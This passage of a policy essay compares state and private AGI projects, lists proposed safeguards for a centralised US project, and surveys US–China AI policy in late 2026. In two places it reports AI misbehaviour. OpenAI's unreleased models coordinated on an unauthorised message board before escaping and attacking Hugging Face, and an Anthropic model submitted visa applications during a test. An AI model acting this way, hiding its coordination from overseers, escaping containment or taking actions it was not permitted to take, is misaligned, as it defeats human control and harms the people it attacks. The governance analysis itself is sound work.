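Katzke and Futerman's worry about democracy applies even if no one starts a war. If one organisation has the only superintelligent system, whoever directs that organisation has power that no one else can match. Several competing developers can at least test one another's systems, hire one another's critics and offer customers an alternative. For this reason, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that merging the leading Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good.

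The usual reply is that power over AI is already concentrated in the hands of unelected people. Gibbons makes this point in her criticism of nuclear comparisons. She compares AI executives with a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone, but thinks the comparison fails because they face different restraints. Congress can impeach a president, the cabinet can start the process of removing one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. The heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors. She concludes that the remedy is to oversee and regulate everyone involved.

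Her comparison favours a state project only if those restraints would survive it. Officers can refuse an order because a president needs their help to carry it out. A president with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, analysts and police would need much less human help, and an aligned system might not refuse. The project could train its systems to reject illegal orders, but the people running it would decide how to train them.

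Gibbons also compares how people safeguard nuclear weapons and AI. The US Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies cannot easily safeguard their models in the same way, because their business depends on getting as many people as possible to use them. She accepts that they have taken some steps, such as limiting early access to powerful models.

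A state project could address part of this problem, since it would not need customers and could keep its best model in one guarded building. But the escape of OpenAI's unreleased models in July 2026 suggests that this might not be enough. Before escaping and attacking the AI company Hugging Face, the models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. Guards can protect a warhead from outsiders, but an AI project also has to contain the system itself, and a government would have to learn how to do that just as a company would.

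### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US project to develop AGI less dangerous if it happens, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the United States should have one. She wants the project's leaders to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to stay willing to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what they would do with AGI. She proposes seven safeguards to turn these aims into procedures.

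Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and whenever effective compute grew by a set amount. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Companies have chosen different amounts. OpenAI's rules called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

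Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, a US system for intelligence about immediate threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who objected to a decision could dissent anonymously through a separate channel, with someone else representing them.

The project would define in advance which risks required it to stop. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, work would continue only if the team could make a positive case that the next stage was safe.

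Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would legally need the board's approval before training a new model or giving an existing one more access.

Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk. A separate team, not responsible for managing the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

In a geopolitics division, specialists would follow rivals' progress and plan for events such as the theft of a model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

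**Verification.** One team would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips.

The project would have a plan for AI systems that carry out research. The board would limit what these systems could do, and oversight would increase as they sped up the research. The project would also prepare a list of safety questions for them to work on.

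Several of these would have helped the atomic scientists. Szilard's petition would have had a route past Groves, and a geopolitics division might have told the laboratories that Germany was not close to a bomb, if its findings reached the staff as well as the leaders. The board is the most important of the seven, because the others produce warnings and the board could act on them. A president would also resent the board more than the other six. Congress barely supervised the Manhattan Project, and its members would be voting to let a few experts stop a programme they had just funded to win a race. They would have to create the board before the project started, while the project's supporters still needed their votes.

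Even a good board would struggle to order a pause if the project's lead was short. A six-month pause is an easy decision when the nearest rival is two years behind, but a very hard one when the gap is only three months.

### A national project compared with the alternatives

Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with three other futures. In the first, countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, which they call an off switch, and eventually use it to halt frontier development until they know how to continue safely. In the second, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do now. In the third, countries slow one another down with threats of sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. They base the national project on the writing of Aschenbrenner and of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and rate each future on four risks:

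| | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project carries less risk of misuse than light regulation, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. It carries more risk of war and of lasting bad government, and no less risk of losing control of AI. Barnett and Scher evidently do not believe that a single project would use its freedom from domestic rivals to be much more careful. It would have to succeed at nearly all of the tasks they list, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, preventing a seizure of power and aligning its systems.

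The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The comparison also somewhat favours the halt, because the halt's low ratings assume that countries have agreed to stop and can enforce the agreement, which Barnett and Scher themselves call difficult. A government that tried for a halt and failed would end up in one of the other scenarios, possibly with less time to prepare.

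The case for an off switch is stronger than the case for a halt. A government can want the ability to stop AI without being sure that AI will kill everyone, just as a factory owner who expects no accident still installs an emergency stop. The monitoring needed for an off switch would also help against terrorists and make a deal with China easier to verify. A country could pay for most of this work while still undecided about a national AI project.

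### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a Manhattan Project in AI. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs the mission, using the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime programme. The department is connecting the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models on them and use AI to plan and run experiments. The order's priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum science and semiconductors.

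By July 2026 the mission had more than $5 billion in commitments, and the department had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed up as partners.

The mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI, and the order does not list making AI safer among its priorities. Some of the projects may help indirectly. A scientist who uses a model to design a reactor part needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and a method for finding that out could be useful elsewhere. But there is no sign of a dedicated programme for alignment or control, so it would be misleading to count any definite share of the $5 billion as AI safety funding. Even one per cent would be $50 million, more than the whole of Britain's Alignment Project.

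The department could spend such money well. Its laboratories have secure buildings, large computers and staff who already handle dangerous knowledge. In 2025 its nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a tool that detects when someone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. Safety research is missing from the mission because nobody included it in the goal.

Genesis is a weak test of whether a state project would provoke sabotage, because it does not aim at AGI and China has little reason to fear it more than it fears the AI companies. It is better evidence of how the Manhattan comparison can change purpose in Washington. Hammond and others used the name to ask for safety funding, and the government adopted it for a project with other aims.

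### What Washington and Beijing have done since September 2026

In autumn 2026 the US government began to pay more attention to the dangers of AI, though it did not start an AGI project. On 4 October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name can mislead, because the administration has told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force is meant to coordinate federal policy, keep the United States in the lead and examine the risks, and that it will not act as an AI research laboratory. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical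 infrastructure.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

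They did warn companies not to delay reporting accidents, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which AI developers would give the government early warning of breaches and other failures. Hastings-Woodhouse wants similar reporting inside a state project, but the government can have it without owning anything. The system would work better if the law required developers to report.

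On 3 December members of the force met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company has until the end of 2026 to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop models from getting into systems they should not. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These commitments are useful if the companies keep them, but the companies will choose and pay their own auditors.

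Other departments have put more emphasis on winning. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists protecting American leadership from foreign misuse among the task force's aims. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office. The Pentagon's head of AI said the office's mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. A Chinese planner reading that would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted its lead mainly for safety research.

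The United States and China have at least started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a September summit to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November. China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

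Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue's aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has held a formal session.

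The incident channel may prove the most valuable part. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack and respond in kind. A prompt call from Washington could prevent that without requiring either country to slow its AI development. An agreement to slow down is much further away. At a regional summit in Shenzhen during the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.
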